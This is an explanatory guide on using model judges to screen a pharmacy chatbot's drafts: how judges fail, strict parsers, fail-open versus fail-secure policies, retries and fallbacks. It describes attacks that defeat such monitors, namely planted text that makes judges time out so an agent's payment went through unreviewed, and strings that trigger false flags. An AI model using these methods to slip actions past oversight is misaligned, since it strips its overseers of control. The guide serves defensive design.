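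Choosing judges from different model families helps only sometimes. Chen and colleagues compared mixed groups of three small judges with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, both using a majority vote. On replies from GLM-4-9B, the mixed groups typically flagged fewer harmless replies than the three copies (3.5% against 5.4%), but they also caught fewer harmful ones (43.6% against 49.6%). On replies from Qwen3-14B, the mixed groups caught more harmful replies (49.5% against 37.9%) but flagged over twice as many harmless ones. A larger model labelled the replies as harmful or harmless, so these figures measure agreement with that model.

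In one of their cases, a user asked for a story in which girls humiliate a boy, and phi-4 wrote it. All three copies of Llama passed the story, but in a mixed group, a Qwen and a Gemma model outvoted the Llama. Mixing model families helped here, but it wouldn't have if all three had made the same mistake. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on judging chatbots' psychological safety, argues that in general, diverse judges cancel out one another's random errors but not an error they all make in the same direction. Schwinn and colleagues likewise found kinds of request on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

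The pharmacy should probably start with one judge, whichever performs best on the pharmacy's own test set, and preferably from a different model family than the responder. If that judge blocks too many acceptable replies, a second one could recheck only the blocked replies, about 1% of the total, and release those it considers acceptable. This adds few judge calls, but the second judge will also release some real violations. If the first judge misses too many violations, the pharmacy could instead have a second judge also block replies, but only those that mention a medicine, so that the extra false positives don't affect customers asking about parcels.

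## What to do when the judge's output is missing or malformed

The judge sometimes returns neither "allow" nor "block", and the backend still has to handle the draft. The pharmacy's calculations so far leave out this case.

### How a judge can fail to give a verdict

Suppose the pharmacy asks its judge for JSON with two fields. The field `gives_dose` must be true or false, and `verdict` must be "allow" or "block". The judge can fail in at least eight ways.

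| Failure | What the backend receives |
|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing within the time limit |
| Provider error | An error code, for example because the provider is overloaded |
| Refusal to judge | A statement that the model can't help with this content |
| Cut-off text | The start of an answer that ran into the length limit |
| Invalid JSON | A sentence of explanation, or data with a bracket missing |
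| Missing field | `gives_dose` but no `verdict` |
| Unknown label | A verdict of "probably fine" |
| Contradictory fields | "allow", but with `gives_dose` set to true |

Malformed answers can be common. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) used a judge to check programmers' messages for passwords and confidential information before the messages reached a coding assistant, and required the judge to answer with a JSON object. On 927 test messages, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b produced valid JSON 89.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 84.5%, while Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 always did.

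Refusals are rarer but may recur on the same content. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, used Claude to score answers to a set of test questions. Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The scoring software averaged the other four without reporting that two were missing. The provider's interface had marked each refusal with a stop reason specific to refusals, so a program could have counted them. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) records refusals separately from unreadable answers because the two reveal different things about a judge.

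### A parser that releases only on an exact "allow"

The code that reads the judge's answer is called a parser. A strict parser for the pharmacy would work like this:

```
function may_release(result):
    if result is missing, late or an error: return false
    if the judge stopped before finishing: return false
    data = read the whole answer as JSON
    if that fails: return false
    if the fields are not exactly verdict and gives_dose: return false
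    return data.verdict == "allow" and data.gives_dose == false
```

If the function itself crashes, the backend also treats the result as false. A more lenient parser looks only for bad news:

```
function may_release(result):
    if result contains "unsafe": return false
    return true
```

A lenient check, which blocks a draft only if the judge's output contains the word "unsafe", works when the judge answers "safe" or "unsafe". But it also releases the draft after a timeout, an error or a refusal, because none of these contains that word.

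The lenient parser can also stop working when the pharmacy changes its judge. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks and defences against them, lists its rules for reading the verdicts of six judges. Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe", Granite Guardian answers "yes" if the text is harmful, and YuFeng-XGuard gives a risk code, with "sec" for safe text. If the pharmacy replaced Llama Guard with Granite Guardian and kept the lenient parser, the parser would never find the word "unsafe", so the pharmacy would release every draft. A strict parser written for Llama Guard's labels would block every draft instead, which the pharmacy would notice within minutes.

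Park and colleagues designed their system to block a message whenever it couldn't read the judge's answer, but in their tests they extracted verdicts from the 93 answers that weren't valid JSON. With this extraction, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrongly blocked 3.0% of acceptable messages. Blocking all 93 would have raised that rate to about 13%, assuming malformed answers were as common for acceptable messages as for sensitive ones.

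Extracting a verdict from the judge's answer is risky, however, because judges often quote the text they are judging. A customer's message could include text that looks like a verdict. If the judge quoted it while explaining its decision, a program that looks for the first readable verdict might find hers. The pharmacy would do better to choose a judge that reliably produces valid answers.

Parsing the judge's output carefully doesn't help if the backend never calls the judge. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, warns that the controller must not carry out the model's raw command just because the checking program has crashed. It makes the check a mandatory step before any command reaches the motors. In the pharmacy's backend, the code that sends a reply to the customer should likewise require a positive result from `may_release`, so that the draft stays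 unsent if the judge is skipped.

### What constrained output can and can't prevent

Many providers let a developer submit a *schema*, a formal description of the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. The provider's software then restricts the judge as it writes. Before each token, it rules out every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

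P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(s) if t is in A; otherwise P′(t) = 0

P(t) is the probability the judge originally assigned to token t, A is the set of tokens the schema permits next, and the sum runs over every token s in A.

With a schema, a finished answer is always valid JSON, has both fields and uses only the permitted labels. The judge can still time out, hit a provider error or reach its length limit halfway through the object, and the provider may return a refusal instead. The two fields can also contradict each other unless the schema links them. The pharmacy could avoid this by asking for a single field, but the second one helps catch errors, such as when the judge answers "allow" but also reports that the draft gives a dose.

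A schema can also hide a failure. Suppose that, without a schema, a judge would begin a refusal with a probability of 90%, answer "allow" with 6% and answer "block" with 4%. If the schema rules out the refusal, rescaling the other two probabilities raises "allow" to 60%. The backend then receives a well-formed verdict that is little better than a guess. The pharmacy could reduce this risk by adding a third label, "unsure", which the parser would treat like any other answer that isn't "allow". Park and colleagues gave their judge a similar option, "review".

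Valid form says little about accuracy. The table shows how the four judges did when they all received the same written policy.

| Judge | Answers in valid JSON | Sensitive messages missed | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.9% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 35.9% | 14.7% |

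Claude Haiku 4.5 never made a formatting error, but it missed almost four times as many sensitive messages as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Park and colleagues had refined the policy using gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which may have given that model an advantage.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, gives an example of a well-formed verdict that it counts as wrong. A user asked for a translation of a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed warnings about it as scaremongering. The model translated it without comment. One judge, YuFeng-XGuard, called the reply safe, but the benchmark labels it unsafe, as did another judge, MD-Judge. People could reasonably dispute that label, since translating a claim isn't endorsing it. But a parser can't detect this kind of mistake, because the verdict follows the required format.

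### Why a missing verdict should block the draft

The pharmacy uses a judge because it doesn't trust the responder to follow the dosing rule every time. If the backend released a draft without a valid verdict, the pharmacy would be relying on the responder alone, just as it would without a judge.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this mistake "failing open". A product fails open when an error makes it fall back to a less secure state than others available. MITRE says that designers usually do this to keep the product working and reduce support costs, and that it can give administrators a false sense of security. The entry cites Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which advised designers to deny access by default and define the conditions for granting it.

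One reason for the principle is that programmers make mistakes. If a system grants access only under stated conditions, a mistake will usually make it refuse someone who should get in, and that person will complain. If it instead lists the cases it must refuse, a mistake will usually let in someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice. The pharmacy's two parsers differ in the same way.

STIG Viewer (2023), a website that reproduces US military security requirements, applies the principle to code. A program should handle a failure through the same code path as a refusal, so a function that checks whether a user is authorised should return false if an error occurs.

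OWASP also gave the problem its own category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", in the 2025 edition of its main list of web application risks. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), the category covers applications that fail to prevent or notice an unusual situation, or that respond to it badly. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses under it, including failing open, ignoring a function's return value and having no default for cases the programmer didn't foresee. The lenient parser has the last two.

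These sources are about security in general, and none compares the harm of a leaked dose with the harm of leaving a customer's question about her parcel unanswered. The harm from blocking depends on how often the judge fails and on which replies.

### Failures that an attacker can cause

The customer may be able to make the judge fail, because she writes part of what it reads and can influence the rest through the responder. Judge failures may therefore coincide with violations, which would rarely happen if the failures were random.

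MITRE's example of failing open is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. If an attacker overflows the switch's table of addresses, the switch may start sending every message to every machine, so the attacker receives messages meant for other machines.

In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar attack on judges that check AI agents' actions. They planted text that resembled the judge's method of analysis, such as categories of risk to assess. The judge treated this text as part of its task and reasoned for far longer than usual. Text optimised against one open model also worked on eight others, making their answers 13 to 63 times as long.

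In one experiment, researchers hid such text in the pages of a shopping website and gave an agent ten tasks on the site. A judge had to approve each of the agent's actions within 30 seconds.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, timeout means allow | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, timeout means block | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When a timeout meant allow, the agent completed a purchase and submitted the payment almost without review, because the judge had timed out on 10 of the 11 steps. When a timeout meant block, 34 of the agent's 55 actions failed. With only ten tasks, the differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, but both settings had clear drawbacks.

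Limiting the length of the judge's answer shortens the delay the attack causes but doesn't solve the problem. If the judge reaches the limit before giving its verdict, the backend receives truncated text instead of a timeout and faces the same choice. Filtering the attack text beforehand didn't help either, because a standard injection detector gave it a near-zero probability of being an attack. Zhou and colleagues also warn that more capable judges may reason for even longer. Their results on this are mixed, since in the shopping test the attack slowed GPT-4o mini far more than DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

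In a test with several cooperating agents, attack text in a tool's output made the judge's answers 9.7 times as long on average, compared with 1.6 times for attack text in the user's instructions. The pharmacy's judge is less exposed if it reads only the policy, the customer's message and the draft, because text planted in a product page then reaches it only if the responder repeats it.

The judge can also fail on conversations that contain violations when nobody is attacking. Claude's refusals in the Portuguese test were on safety questions, and a judge may refuse to assess a conversation about an overdose.

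### The cost of each choice

In the last section's example, 1,000 of the million replies (0.1%) break the dosing rule. If the judge fails to give a valid verdict on 0.2% of replies, 2,000 have no verdict. The table counts only these 2,000 replies.

| Policy | Violating replies released | Acceptable replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open, random failures | 2 | 0 |
| Fail-open, every violation makes the judge fail | 1,000 | 0 |
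| Fail-secure, random failures | 0 | 1,998 |
| Fail-secure, every violation makes the judge fail | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fail-secure, random failures, one independent retry | 0 | about 4 |

If the judge fails at random, 0.1% of the 2,000 replies without a valid verdict break the rule, so failing open releases two violations. That adds little to the 50 that the judge in the last section missed while giving valid verdicts. But if every violation makes the judge fail, failing open releases all 1,000 violations, as many as the pharmacy would release with no judge.

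Whether failing secure is worth it depends on how much worse a released violation is than a blocked acceptable reply. Failing secure costs less if:

C_v / C_a > (f_a / f_v) × (1 − v) / v

Here C_v is the cost of releasing a violation, C_a is the cost of blocking an acceptable reply, and v is the share of replies that break the rule. The judge's failure rates on violating and acceptable replies are f_v and f_a.

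If the judge fails equally often on violations and acceptable replies, a released violation must be at least 999 times as harmful as a blocked acceptable reply to justify blocking. The pharmacy might not think it is that harmful, because some of the doses would be correct and blocking each violation would also deny 999 customers an answer. If the judge fails 50 times as often on violations, the threshold falls to about 20. If every violation makes the judge fail, as in the table's worst case, the threshold is 1.

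Blocking is therefore most justified when attackers can make the judge fail. The pharmacy should block the reply whenever the judge fails, because it can't assume the judge's failures are random and a customer who gets no reply can still ask a pharmacist.

### When a retry helps

Retrying the judge call is the easiest way to reduce wrongly blocked replies. If each attempt fails independently 0.2% of the time, both attempts fail on 4 in a million replies (0.2% × 0.2%). This works for brief network faults and occasional formatting errors.

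Retrying doesn't work if the cause of the failure persists. A judge that refuses to assess a certain subject will probably refuse again, and text that sends it into endless reasoning will do the same next time. If the length limit cut off the judge's answer, the retry needs a higher limit. During an outage, every retry fails until the provider recovers, and the extra requests may slow the recovery. If 10% of the 2,000 failures had lasting causes, one retry would leave about 203 blocked replies instead of 4.

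The backend should retry only if it has no valid verdict, never after a "block". Bellibatlu and colleagues found that judges don't always give the same verdict on an identical request. If a judge misses 5% of violations and the backend asks once more after every block, a violating draft gets two chances to pass, and the judge would miss 9.75% of violations if its answers were independent. It is also better to treat an answer with contradictory fields as a block, because the judge read the draft and reported a dose in it.

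A retry should repeat the original request word for word. Across 25 judges, rewording the instructions changed verdicts more often than repeating them did, so the judge may be less accurate on a reworded retry than it was in the pharmacy's tests.

The customer has to wait during all of this. In Park and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b gave half of its verdicts within 0.7 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, but the system waited up to 10 seconds for a verdict. With that limit and one retry, a customer could wait 20 seconds for a message referring her to a pharmacist. The pharmacy's system could stop waiting after about four seconds and retry once if its judge were as fast.

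### What common software does by default

Developers who use ready-made software may have a failure policy they never chose. The table compares the library documented in Mend's *Error handling*, the Mozilla.ai software described in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI's Guardrails, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and AISIX, a gateway that passes requests between applications and model providers. *Guardrail Behavior* documents AISIX's checks.

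| Software | If a check fails to run or can't be read | Setting that changes this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Continues | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Mend's library | Continues, and marks the check as failed | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail | Rejects the text if it finds no readable verdict | None given |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Depends on the check | Varies |
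| AISIX 0.11.0 and later | Blocks | `fail_open: true` |

OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of what can make a check fail. If a developer misspelled the judge's name under the default setting, every check would fail and report no violation. Mend's library also reports no violation when a check fails, but it adds an `execution_failed` field that the application can inspect.

Changing the setting only makes the library raise an error, so the pharmacy's code must still catch that error and withhold the draft. If the code logs the error and continues, the application still fails open. The setting also has no effect on a check that runs normally and returns the wrong verdict.

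NVIDIA tells developers to test how each required check behaves during timeouts, provider errors and malformed results, and to return a safe reply if a check can't produce a trustworthy decision. The pharmacy can run these tests by replacing the judge with a small program that produces each of the eight failures in turn.

Updates can change the policy too. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX let requests through by default if it couldn't reach an external checking service, but now it blocks them. Newer versions also apply the `fail_open` setting to the gateway's own filters for keywords and personal data, which it didn't affect before, so a forgotten `fail_open: true` in an old configuration can start letting through requests that those filters can't read.

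For external services, AISIX has separate settings for checks on messages and checks on replies. The pharmacy's backend could do the same. If the check on an incoming message fails to return a usable result, the backend could let the message through, because the judge will still read the draft reply. If the check on the draft fails in this way, no later check can stop a bad reply from reaching the customer.

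The names of these policies are confusing because sources use "fail-safe" in opposite senses. OpenAI and Mend call continuing after an error "fail-safe" and stopping "fail-secure". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean denying access, and MITRE likewise contrasts "failing safe" with "fail functional", its term for keeping a product running at the expense of security. OpenAI's "fail-safe" is therefore close to MITRE's "fail functional".

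Door locks are one source of the confusion. A fail-safe lock opens when the power fails, so that people can leave a burning building, while a fail-secure lock stays shut to protect what is inside. "Safe" can therefore refer to the people or the property. "Fail-open" and "fail-closed" are clearer because they describe what happens to the traffic, though a developer should still check what the software does.

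### The case for fail-open

Failing secure makes the assistant depend on two services instead of one. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a tianpan.co blog post on running such systems, describes a recurring kind of incident in which the main model works normally all night, but every request fails for 40 minutes because the safety classifier has timed out. The error-handling code turns each timeout into a refusal, which the engineer who wrote it never thought of as a policy choice.

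If the responder and the judge are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are available 99.8% of the time, so adding the judge raises downtime from about 43 minutes a month to 86. If the pharmacy's million replies were spread evenly over a month, a single 40-minute outage would block about 930 of them, nearly half as many as random failures at a rate of 0.2% would block in the whole month.

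Failing secure also gives an attacker a way to shut down the service. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, when several agents shared one judge, a single poisoned document delayed the other agents by around two minutes. At the pharmacy, one customer could slow everyone's replies if they all shared the same limited capacity. The backend can contain this by limiting how much of the judge's time each customer may use.

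Failing open doesn't protect against every attack of this kind. tianpan.co cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 flag over 97% of the requests that contained them. The judge's verdicts were well-formed, so an application that fails open would have blocked those requests too.

The argument for failing open is stronger if the judge prevents only minor harm. tianpan.co gives the example of a coding assistant whose output filter mostly catches secrets that programmers included by accident. If the filter is down for ten minutes, it may be better to run the assistant without it than to shut the assistant off. The post considers failing open much riskier for a healthcare service whose filter enforces a regulatory boundary, and recommends choosing a policy for each part of an application.

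The pharmacy might want to fail open for questions about parcels and fail secure for questions about medicines. But it would need a reliable way to tell them apart, since a draft could contain a dose even in a conversation about a parcel.

### Between releasing and blocking

When the judge fails, the pharmacy can send the customer the fixed reply that refers her to a pharmacist instead of an error message. That reply doesn't need a judge because staff wrote and approved it beforehand. *AuthGuard-R* uses the same idea for robots. If the check fails, the robot can't continue its task, but it may still carry out a few approved actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

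The pharmacy could have its own list of approved actions. Ordinary code could look up a parcel's status and put it into a fixed sentence, without any text from the responder. That would keep the most common service running during a judge outage, with no risk of releasing a dose.

The fixed reply should always include the emergency number as well as the pharmacist's, since the blocked draft may have been an urgent warning to call an ambulance. It should also be the same whether the judge blocked the draft or failed, so that an attacker can't tell which messages made the judge fail. *Guardrail Behavior* describes error messages that name the type of failure, which helps the developer, but the pharmacy should keep those details in the logs with the verdicts.

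A second judge from a different provider can take over when the first gives no valid verdict. This helps during outages, and the second judge may assess content that the first refuses to. The backend should parse its answer just as strictly and block the draft if the second judge also gives no valid verdict. The pharmacy also has to test the second judge on the dosing rule, since it may judge every reply during an outage.

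A smaller model or a simpler check is a cheaper fallback. tianpan.co suggests a search for forbidden patterns, a small local classifier or stored verdicts for repeated prompts. But an attacker who can make the main judge fail can force the application to use the weaker check. MITRE's definition of failing open includes this case, with the example of a program that falls back to its weakest encryption. It is safer to limit what the weaker check may release. The pharmacy could let it pass only drafts with no numbers or medicine names, and send the fixed reply otherwise. Stored verdicts are safe only if the draft, the conversation and the policy are exactly the same as before.

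A person can review drafts that no judge has assessed. If the judge failed on 2,000 of a million replies a month, a pharmacist would have about 67 drafts a day to read. One retry would reduce that to a handful a month if failures were independent. Nobody could review the 930 replies from a 40-minute outage in time to help those customers, so the backend would still need the fixed reply.

The backend should count missing and malformed verdicts by type, separately from real blocks, so that alerts help staff find the cause. *Guardrail Behavior* describes how AISIX labels blocks by whether a failed check or a policy match caused them, and separately counts the requests it lets through unchecked. A sudden rise across all customers suggests an outage, while a cluster of timeouts from one account or product page suggests an attack. A steady number of refusals on one subject suggests that the pharmacy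 needs a different judge for that subject.

Before serving customers, the backend can also send the judge one draft that clearly gives a dose and one that clearly doesn't. If the judge doesn't answer "block" to the first and "allow" to the second, startup should fail. This would catch a misspelled model name, an expired access key or a parser written for another judge's labels.
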